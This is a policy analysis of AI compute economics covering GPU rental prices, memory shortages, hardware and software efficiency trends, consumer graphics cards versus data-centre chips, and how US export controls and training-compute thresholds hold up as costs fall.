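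### How rents rise while chips improve

The price of renting a chip depends on how many chips exist and how much customers will currently pay to use them, whereas the cost of making one depends on materials, factories and design. Manufacturers need many months to add capacity, so when demand jumps, customers bid up rents on a nearly fixed stock of chips, and the extra money goes to whoever already owns them.

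The B200 shows how far rental prices can diverge from the cost of the hardware. TrendForce gives its launch price as around $500,000, which must refer to a server of eight, or $62,500 per chip. At $2.80 an hour, the owner needs about 22,300 hours of rental, or two and a half years, to recover that sum. At $8.92, it takes 7,000 hours, or less than ten months (中财网 gives about nine). Neither calculation includes electricity, the building or idle time.

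Scarce memory is one cause of the shortage. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI describes it as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The processor can't be used until this is done, so a shortage of either memory or packaging limits how many chips can be made.

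Rising memory prices can offset part of the savings from faster chips. For example, a chip might cost $8,000 to make, half of it for memory. If its successor is twice as fast but its memory costs twice as much, and its other parts cost the same, the new chip costs $12,000 to make. The manufacturing cost per unit of speed then falls by 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if memory prices had not changed.

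Liu, in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, attributes recent increases in the price of Nvidia's servers to scarce memory and other components. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, says Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 per cent on servers shipping in early 2027. A 15 per cent increase would reduce a year's gain in performance per dollar from 30 per cent to 13 per cent (1.30/1.15).

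Nvidia's profit is the other large part of the price. The company has reported gross margins above 70 per cent in recent financial years, so making its products takes less than 30 cents of each dollar of sales. While customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia has little reason to pass on a fall in its costs. If competition grows, it could cut prices a lot and still make a gross profit. If the margin fell from 75 to 50 per cent, the price would halve with no change in the technology.

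Supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Parekh reports that JPMorgan expects 23.3 million AI chips to ship in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. Whether this ends the shortage depends on demand and on whether data centres can find room and power for the chips.

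### A forecast of a compute shortage

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the number of tokens the world's newest chips could produce with the number people might want. The researchers imagined that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Those 3.4 million chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

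Their model splits each request into two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly limited by arithmetic speed. They then produce the answer one token at a time, which is mostly limited by how fast they can read memory. Operators can overlap the two kinds of work, so the total time is roughly the larger of total arithmetic time and total memory time. The researchers compared the model's predictions with 111 real tests from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX database and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed.

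After this correction, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for prompts of 25,000, and 500 million for prompts of 128,000. Long prompts are typical of AI agents that write software. To estimate demand, the researchers took reported usage at Meta and Apple and assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily. They arrived at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

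The growth rates matter more than these levels. Epoch AI estimated that supply grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Google and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply after about five months on the high estimate of demand and a little over three years on the low one. With the longest prompts, the high estimate was already eight times the supply.

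The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models, and falling prices encouraged some of the growth. Better software also lets a smaller model do work that used to need a large one. The supply estimate leaves out 60 per cent of the world's capacity, and the demand estimate counts only software engineers.

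Events since May only partly support the forecast. Rents rose, as they would in a shortage, but Epoch AI also expected tokens from large models to become more expensive. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents have instead moved in opposite directions this year. 中财网 reports that some trackers show slower growth in token use. If that slowdown lasts while supply keeps more than doubling each year, the shortage could turn into a glut.

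### How much room each source of improvement has left

A shortage affects the price of computing for a few years. Over a decade, the price depends more on whether engineers can keep improving the chips. Epoch AI attributes the most important recent gains to smaller transistors, better chip designs and lower-precision arithmetic.

Smaller transistors let designers fit more computing circuitry into the same area of silicon and use less energy for each operation. These gains continue, but they are getting smaller. TSMC advertises that its 2-nanometre process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into a given area than its previous, 3-nanometre process. Each new process also costs more per wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. If a wafer costs 15 per cent more and holds 15 per cent more transistors, each transistor costs the same as before.

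The transistors in Nvidia's B200 are hardly smaller than those in the H100, because TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same process. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200 has 208 billion on two large pieces joined in one package, and is 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Adding silicon makes a chip faster but also more expensive to make, so it improves performance per dollar much less than it improves speed.

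The largest gain from specialised design came from the switch to tensor cores, which can only happen once. Most of the remaining waste is in moving data. Epoch AI's efficiency estimates for inference (0.65 for arithmetic and 0.30 for memory) imply that perfect use of the hardware would raise arithmetic speed by a factor of at most 1.5 and memory speed by a factor of at most 3.3. Neither gain would increase peak speed.

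The gains from lower precision have the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 multiplies speed by about eight. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, which allows only two values. Epoch AI judges that designers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. A developer who still trains at 8 bits can get a one-time doubling in speed by moving to 4, if the model learns equally well.

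### Physical limits and new designs

*Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) assumes that transistors will stop shrinking at about the size of a silicon atom. It forecasts that GPUs of the present type will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s, so the forecast limit is 1.5 to 15 times its speed.

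Energy sets a more distant limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy that a conventional chip must use to switch transistors and send signals along wires, plus the energy it loses to leakage. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. Epoch AI finds that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

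Neither study sets a limit on price. A chip that never gets faster can still become cheaper once its maker has paid for the factory and rivals offer something similar, as happens with older types of memory. But both studies suggest that an analyst should not extend a trend of 30 per cent or more much beyond the 2030s without assuming a new kind of hardware.

Several companies are building such hardware. Groq and Cerebras put fast memory on the same silicon as the processor, which avoids most of the delay in fetching data but limits how much memory fits on each chip. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so it would fill about 870 of these chips. Other firms do arithmetic inside the memory. Taalas builds a particular model permanently into the chip, which makes the chip fast and efficient but unable to run anything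 else.

These designs could make inference much cheaper within a few years. They are less promising for training, because a chip with a fixed model cannot change its parameters, and training needs far more memory than running the same model. Ordinary GPUs and Google's TPUs therefore remain the most relevant hardware for a training threshold.

### Three rates for planning

A rough calculation helps in choosing a growth rate for computing power per dollar. If chipmakers introduce four new processes over ten years, each with 15 per cent more transistors for the same money, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of 1.75. Moving training from 8 bits to 4 would double that to 3.5, or 13 per cent a year. If competition also cuts Nvidia's margin from 75 to 50 per cent, prices halve and the total rises to 7, or 21 per cent a year. Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years requires a factor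 of 13.8, so better designs and cheaper manufacturing would have to supply another factor of two, which is possible but not assured.

| Rate | Yearly gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Yearly fall in price | Time for a tenfold fall | Price after ten years of a job that costs $100 million today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 13% | 16 years | $25 million |
| Middle | 30% | 23% | 9 years | $7 million |
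| Fast | 50% | 33% | 6 years | $2 million |

The slow rate assumes that memory stays expensive, Nvidia keeps its margin and new designs add little. It matches the low end of AI Impacts' estimates for 32-bit arithmetic, which exclude the one-time gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

The middle rate is the best single choice for a period of five to ten years. It is at the low end of the rates in the long purchase series, which is appropriate because those series include one-time gains. Even this rate depends partly on competition or new designs.

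The fast rate continues the gains buyers saw between 2023 and 2025, which Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate puts at 49 per cent a year. It could hold for several years if a glut of chips forced Nvidia to cut prices while Google and others sold more of their own chips. Sustaining it for a decade would require a 58-fold gain, about eight times what the budget above provides. A regulator whose rule fails when computing becomes cheap should still test the rule at this rate, because the slower rates could make it look safer than it is.

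None of the three rates predicts rents over the next year or two. If the B200's rent fell from $8.92 back to $2.80, a dollar would rent three times as much computing, a gain that takes more than four years at the middle rate. An analyst who measured only that fall would mistake the end of a shortage for rapid technical progress. Prices of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's reported margin help distinguish the two, because both of these should drop when a shortage ends. With technical progress, chips run faster at the same precision and cost no more to make.

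## Comparing consumer graphics cards with data-centre chips

A rule that restricts data-centre chips also has to account for graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop. Nvidia's best card for home computers, the RTX 5090, does about a fifth as much arithmetic per second as an H100 data-centre chip and cost less than a tenth as much at launch. If such cards keep improving, a fixed limit on chip performance will eventually apply to ordinary gaming hardware.

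### Speed at equal precision

Nvidia publishes three speeds for the RTX 5090 with 16-bit numbers: 209.5, 419 and 838 trillion FLOP/s. Only the lowest is comparable with the 990 trillion used so far for the H100.

A chip multiplies two blocks of numbers by multiplying many pairs and adding up the products, keeping the running total at either 16 or 32 bits. A 16-bit total builds up rounding errors, and Nvidia describes 16-bit numbers with a 32-bit total as the format for training. According to Nvidia's technical paper on its Blackwell graphics cards, the 5090 runs at 419 trillion FLOP/s with a 16-bit total but only 209.5 trillion with a 32-bit one. The 838 trillion figure for the 5090 assumes sparse data. The 1,979 trillion on the H100's product page does too, so the usual figure for the H100 is half as large.

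Mixing speeds measured while chips add up results in 16-bit and 32-bit precision can distort a comparison by a factor of two. Epoch AI's hardware table lists the RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, at 330 trillion FLOP/s, its speed when adding in 16-bit precision. That makes the card look a third as fast as the H100, which reaches 990 trillion. When adding in 32-bit precision, the card reaches 165 trillion, a sixth of the H100's speed.

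The next table compares the 5090 with the H100 and Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which Nvidia says is in full production. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, FLOP/s | 210 trillion | 990 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
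| Power | 575 W | up to 700 W | about 2,500 W, with its share of the data centre |
| Price | $1,999 at launch, $6,599 in November 2026 | about $26,000 in 2025 | no list price |

The H100 is 4.7 times as fast as the 5090, has 2.5 times the memory and reads it 1.9 times as fast. The widest gap is in the speed of connections between chips. The 5090 uses PCIe, the standard slot for plugging parts into a computer, while the H100 also has NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, which Nvidia rates at seven times the speed of PCIe.

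Rubin is 19 times as fast as the 5090 at 16 bits and 42 times as fast at 8 bits, where the gap is wider because Nvidia gave Rubin unusually fast arithmetic for short numbers. Rubin's lead is partly due to its size, as each chip combines two large pieces of silicon. The H100 also leads the 5090, even though it has fewer transistors (80 billion compared with 92 billion), so much of the difference must come from what the designers used the transistors for and which features Nvidia chose to enable.

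### What the buyer of an AI chip pays for

The 5090 went on sale on 30 January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. At that price, it provided 105 billion FLOP/s per dollar, 2.8 times the 38 billion provided by an H100 at $26,000. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* put the advantage of high-end consumer cards at three to six times. The 5090 comes near the top of that range only if its speed is measured with sums accumulated in 16-bit precision.

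Shortages have since removed this advantage. The cheapest 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599 in mid-November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, a dollar bought 32 billion FLOP/s, slightly less than it bought with an H100 at its 2025 price. If the H100's price has risen by a fifth since 2025, the two offer the same arithmetic per dollar. Below about $5,500, the 5090 offers more than an H100 at $26,000. The card's advantage will probably return when the shortage ends.

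The H100 is cheaper to run, but it would take about nine years for the savings on electricity to make up for its higher price. Matching one H100 takes 4.7 of the gaming cards, which together draw about 2,700 watts instead of 700. Running them continuously at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1,800 a year to the electricity bill, but at launch prices they would cost $16,500 less than the H100.

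Memory also costs more on the H100. At launch prices, $1,000 buys 3 gigabytes on an H100, compared with 16 on a 5090. In return, the H100 has more memory on each chip and much faster links between chips. Five 5090s have 160 gigabytes in total, but each card can use only its own 32 gigabytes directly and has to fetch anything else through a PCIe slot.

Nvidia can charge for memory separately from processing power. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes how the company uses the same chip in the 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for professionals. The RTX PRO 6000 has about a tenth more processing units enabled and three times as much memory, at 96 gigabytes.

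The price of an AI chip also includes permission to use it commercially. Nvidia's licence for the software that runs its consumer cards forbids their use in data centres, and IAPS adds that buyers who use them there get limited support and warranty cover. A cloud company therefore cannot fill a data centre with gaming cards, however much computing power they offer per dollar. Buyers willing to break the licence are less constrained.

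### When a gaming card matches an H100

If the H100 is *G* times as fast as a consumer card, and consumer cards get faster by a fraction *g* each year, they catch up after ln *G* / ln(1 + *g*) years. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning hardware has grown 36 per cent a year. At that rate, closing a 4.7-fold gap takes ln 4.7 / ln 1.36, or about five years. A consumer card would therefore match the H100's arithmetic speed in early 2030, five years after the 5090's launch.

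Epoch's rate covers AI chips as well as gaming cards, and gaming cards have improved more slowly. The next table extends the trend from Nvidia's last three top cards.

| | Speed at 16 bits, FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (September 2020) | 71 trillion | 24 GB | 936 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 (September 2022) | 165 trillion | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 (January 2025) | 210 trillion | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
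| Average gain per year | 28% | 7% | 16% |
| H100's lead over the RTX 5090 | 4.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Year a card matches the H100 | 2031 | 2039 | 2029 |

Memory size on gaming cards is growing slowly. The 4090 had no more memory than the 3090, and the 5090 added only a third. On this trend, a gaming card would match the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth by 2031 but would take another eight years to reach the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. PCIe links would also need to double in speed three more times to pass the H100's NVLink, and those on Nvidia's top gaming cards doubled only once between 2022 and 2025.

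Three cards are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress between them was uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that the 4090 was 132 per cent faster than the 3090, but the 5090 was only 27 per cent faster than the 4090. If cards kept improving at the slower pace, they would not match the H100's arithmetic speed until about 2040.

Power use is another reason to doubt the earlier dates. The top card's power rose from 350 to 575 watts over the same three generations, which accounts for nearly half of the gain in speed. If power kept rising at that rate, the card that matched the H100 in 2031 would draw almost 1,200 watts. An ordinary American wall socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts for the whole computer. Speed per watt has grown only 14 per cent a year, so without further increases in power, the top card would not match the H100 until late 2036.

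All these dates use the H100 as a fixed benchmark, but leading developers move on to newer chips. When the H100 came out in 2022, it was six times as fast as the best gaming card and had 3.3 times as much memory. Rubin is 19 times as fast as the best gaming card of 2026 and has nine times as much memory. AI chips have improved by roughly 40 per cent a year over this period and gaming cards by less, so on current trends the best gaming cards will never catch up with the best AI chips. IAPS also expects the gap to widen. It estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

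A regulator concerned with the most capable models can therefore keep focusing on data-centre hardware. The date when consumer cards catch up with the H100 matters for a limit written as a fixed number, and for any ability that needs no more computing power than an H100 supplies.

### What could bring the dates forward or push them back

The trend could change most suddenly in memory, because Nvidia already sells a card with the same silicon as the 5090 and more memory than an H100. Nvidia could offer gamers 96 gigabytes in its next generation of consumer cards if memory became cheap and it saw a reason to. IAPS cites news reports that workshops in China already fit consumer cards with larger memory chips and rebuild them to suit data centres.

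In some desktop computers, the main processor and graphics processor share one large pool of memory, which can hold a model too big for any gaming card. The drawback is speed. Suppose such a machine has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 400 gigabytes a second. Producing one token from a model that fills 100 gigabytes then takes a quarter of a second. That is tolerable for one patient user but far too slow for training or a busy service.

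Used AI chips would be a more direct route than gaming cards, since they already have the memory and fast links. The main version of the H100 needs a special server, but another, the H100 NVL, fits an ordinary PCIe slot. It has 94 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 400 watts (less than a 5090) and is four times as fast. A used H100 would have to sell for about $9,400 to match the arithmetic per dollar of a 5090 at its launch price. Owners have little reason to sell at that price while old chips still rent for so much. If there were a glut, second-hand H100s could reach small buyers years before a gaming card matched them.

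The memory shortage, however, is currently raising card prices and may delay the next generation. In *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), TechSpot tracked the cheapest card in stock in ten countries and found a 35 per cent price rise in three months. In *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch*, TechRadar put the 5090 at $9,000 and doubted that the next generation would arrive on time. Each year of delay to a new generation makes the catch-up date about a year later.

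Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards poor at AI, because a customer who can use a cheap card will not buy an expensive data-centre chip. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. The incentive could reverse in China, where export rules might leave consumer cards as the only product an American company can sell to AI developers. Nvidia would then profit from making those cards better at AI.

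### How gaming cards crossed an export limit

Consumer hardware has reached the fixed limit in the American export controls, which measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using the highest result at any precision and ignoring sparsity. An RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,300. This figure is based on the card's fastest mode, which keeps running totals in 16 bits, so it overstates how close gaming cards come to AI chips in training.

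| Chip | Total processing performance |
|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2,300 |
| H20 (made for China) | 2,400 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 |
| H100 | 15,800 |
| Rubin | 140,000 |

The first version of the controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower links. The two chips have the same 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's table. The RTX 4090, released that autumn, also exceeded 4,800, but it could exchange data with other chips only through its PCIe slot, which was too slow for the rule to apply.

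In October 2023 the government dropped the test for links and kept 4,800 as the main limit. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from selling many small chips in place of a large one. The H800 now needed a licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that this definition covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

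The new limit also covered a gaming card. Consumer products were exempt only up to 4,800, and the 4090 exceeded that by 10 per cent. AleksandarK reported in *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs* that the rules barred its export to China from 17 November 2023. The ban was not complete, however. IAPS explains that powerful consumer cards need a licence, but because their makers do not design or market them for data centres, they can qualify for an exception at the discretion of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls.

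Nvidia made a slower card, the RTX 4090D, that it could keep selling in China, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. To get under the US export limit, the card had to be at least 9 per cent slower than the 4090. A 5090 would have to be slowed by 28 per cent. As long as the limit stays the same, Nvidia has to slow each new generation of gaming card for China by a larger percentage, compared with the version sold elsewhere.

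The catch-up formula would have been useful as a warning. In September 2020 the RTX 3090 was at 2,300, so a gaming card needed to improve by a factor of 2.1 to reach 4,800. At 36 per cent a year, that takes 2.4 years, which gives a date of early 2023. The 4090 came out a few months before then.

Designers are adding circuits for multiplying matrices to general-purpose central processors, partly to avoid the delay of sending data to a separate AI chip. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes how the same controls began to cover such processors.

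In December 2024 the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply. In January 2026 the government loosened the rules for some finished chips. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* says that direct exports from the United States to China now get a case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The government still refuses most other exports. An H100 is under both limits, while a B200 exceeds them with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

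The higher limit of 21,000 gives gaming cards more room, but only for a few years. The 5090 is at 6,700, so a card would have to improve by a factor of 3.1 to reach the limit. Gaming cards would get there in late 2028 if they improved by 36 per cent a year, or in late 2029 at their past rate of 28 per cent. They would then be in the category that the government mostly refuses to let China have, unless the exception for consumer products still applied or the government had moved the limit again.

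Classifying a product by its purpose instead of its speed avoids this problem, but relies on what the manufacturer says the product is for. IAPS recommends keeping the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now, because chip designers can easily adapt to a technical definition and nobody has proposed one that would withstand this. It also recommends denying the exception to any future consumer card well suited to large AI jobs.

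### Why many cards are not one large machine

On paper, about 1,400 RTX 5090s have the same 16-bit speed as one rack of 72 Rubin chips. In practice, they could replace the rack only for certain jobs. When each card can work alone, such as when answering questions with a small model that fits in its memory, 1,400 cards do 1,400 times the work of one. Training a large model is different because no single card can hold the whole model and the cards have to keep exchanging results.

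The memory on each chip determines how many chips a training job must be split across. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter and the records needed to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, which takes 50 RTX 5090s, 20 H100s or 6 Rubins. When the job is split across more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more of its time waiting.

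Consumer cards also exchange data more slowly. NVLink connects up to eight H100s in a server. In a Rubin rack, it connects all 72 chips so closely that they behave as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A home computer has room for one or two large cards, so a group of 50 cards has to send most of its data between computers. Sending 32 gigabytes, the contents of one 5090's memory, takes about half a second through the card's PCIe slot, 26 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second office network, and 43 minutes over a home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second.

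Some export rules already reflect this difference. PC Gamer describes a separate control on whole computers that scores them partly on whether their processors can share memory. A server with eight H100s far exceeds its limit, while a machine with several 4090Ds would still not be covered.

A determined and well-funded buyer could still use a large stockpile of gaming cards. Under the same assumptions as before (30 per cent of peak speed for 100 days), a training run the size of GPT-4's needs about 7,800 H100s or 37,000 5090s. At launch prices, the 37,000 gaming cards alone would cost $74 million. If slow links between the cards held them to 10 per cent of peak speed, the buyer would need 110,000.

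IAPS simulated how many consumer cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035 and estimated hundreds of thousands, or even millions. It concluded that the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model of the size IAPS then expected for GPT-5, but would not keep pace with the frontier. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third. Even the full stockpile would probably supply no more than a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so China would have little reason to build one unless its chip industry did badly.

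Such a stockpile would sit in a few large buildings under one owner, unlike cards in private homes. Researchers disagree on whether training across scattered machines could weaken limits on cluster size. Aarne and Petrie, who study how hardware could help enforce international agreements on AI, think that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". By "very powerful" they mean relative to the best models of the time, so their view allows for home computers one day training something as capable as today's models.

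They conclude that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer cards, provided governments stop any one buyer from collecting them in bulk. One reason is that leaders in AI will have far more computing power than anyone using gaming cards, and the growing gap between Rubin and the 5090 supports this. Another is that a late restriction would achieve little. Small groups could still use consumer cards to run models or adapt existing ones, but by the time this proved dangerous, millions would already be in people's homes and a government could not practically recall them.

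## Estimating how long a training threshold will hold

The faster software improves, the sooner a given ability can be trained with too little computing power to meet a training threshold. Estimates of the yearly drop in the FLOP needed for an ability range from about threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25, the EU's threshold, in about seven months to two years.

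### The cost of an ability

The compute cost of training a model with a given ability is

cost = FLOP needed × dollars per FLOP

Suppose that each year software progress cuts the FLOP needed by a factor *s* and hardware progress cuts the price of a FLOP by a factor *h*. If the ability needs *F*₀ FLOP today, at a price of *P*₀ dollars each, its cost after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *F*₀*P*₀ / (*sh*)^*t*

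and it reaches a target cost *C** after

*t* = ln(*F*₀*P*₀ / *C**) / (ln *s* + ln *h*)

This is the model of Pilz and colleagues with a constant rate of improvement for both hardware and software.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 990 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.4×10^18 FLOP in an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the mid-October price for completed rentals, a dollar buys 5.2×10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore costs about $19 million, and one of 10^26 about $192 million. The worked example below is an ability that first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP.

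For that ability to cost $1 million, its price has to fall by a factor of 192. If computing gets 30 per cent cheaper each year and software doesn't improve, this takes about 15 years. At 23 per cent, the middle rate for hardware, it takes 20 years. If software also improves threefold each year, it takes 3.6 years at the faster hardware rate and 3.9 years at the slower one.

The starting price is uncertain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million. It assumes that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which it calls rather optimistic. The $70 million figure also implies that the chip reaches 72 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Starting from $70 million brings forward the date when the run would cost $1 million by almost four years if only hardware improves, at the middle rate, but by only nine months if software also improves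 threefold a year. An error in the rate of software progress matters much more than an error in the starting price. Both starting prices leave out staff and the experiments before the final run.

### Estimates of software progress

The best-known estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 230 models on standard collections of text. Each result measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates this error *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. In its simplest form it is

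*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. They then let the "effective" values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, even for a model whose actual size and data stay the same. The growth that best fits the results is the rate of software progress. Because training takes about 6*ND* operations, growth in effective *N* and growth in effective *D* multiply to give growth in effective compute.

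By this method, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, two to six. Over nine years the gain compounds to about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards.

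*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures ability with scores on benchmarks (standard tests) instead of prediction error. With compute held fixed, better software raised ability by 0.297 units a year on the study's scale. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168 units. A year of software progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure, which comes from comparing small and large models of the same family. Using different families gives estimates ranging from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

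The highest estimate comes from a more direct method, used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its analyst works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of ability on an index of benchmark scores, the analyst picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to measure how fast the requirement fell. The median line shows a 16-fold fall each year. An average that gives some levels more weight, based on judgement, shows a fall of nearly 60-fold (10^1.76).

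In February 2026 Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, including improvements after pre-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times, though Ho said this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
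| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Ability at fixed compute | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute to match an existing ability | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. Frontier progress is how much more the leading developers can do with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier because a follower can reuse published methods and train on the existing model's answers. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is also the more relevant rate for a law meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because the concern is everyone who builds such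 a model after the first developer.

Distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", accounts for some of the gap. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute that trained the student, so distillation looks like extremely fast software progress. A threshold that counts operations the same way also misses the teacher's compute. Better training data has a similar effect, and Ho suspects that it explains more of the measured progress than new algorithms do.

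Progress also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after counting other innovations from published research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

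They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation is long, from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to models of about 10^23 FLOP.

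If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured gain came from using the same design in ever larger runs. A transformer that first shows an ability at 10^26 FLOP has already had that benefit, so the compute needed for the ability would fall more slowly than threefold a year unless new methods or better data made up the difference. Small developers would also have gained less from software progress than large ones.

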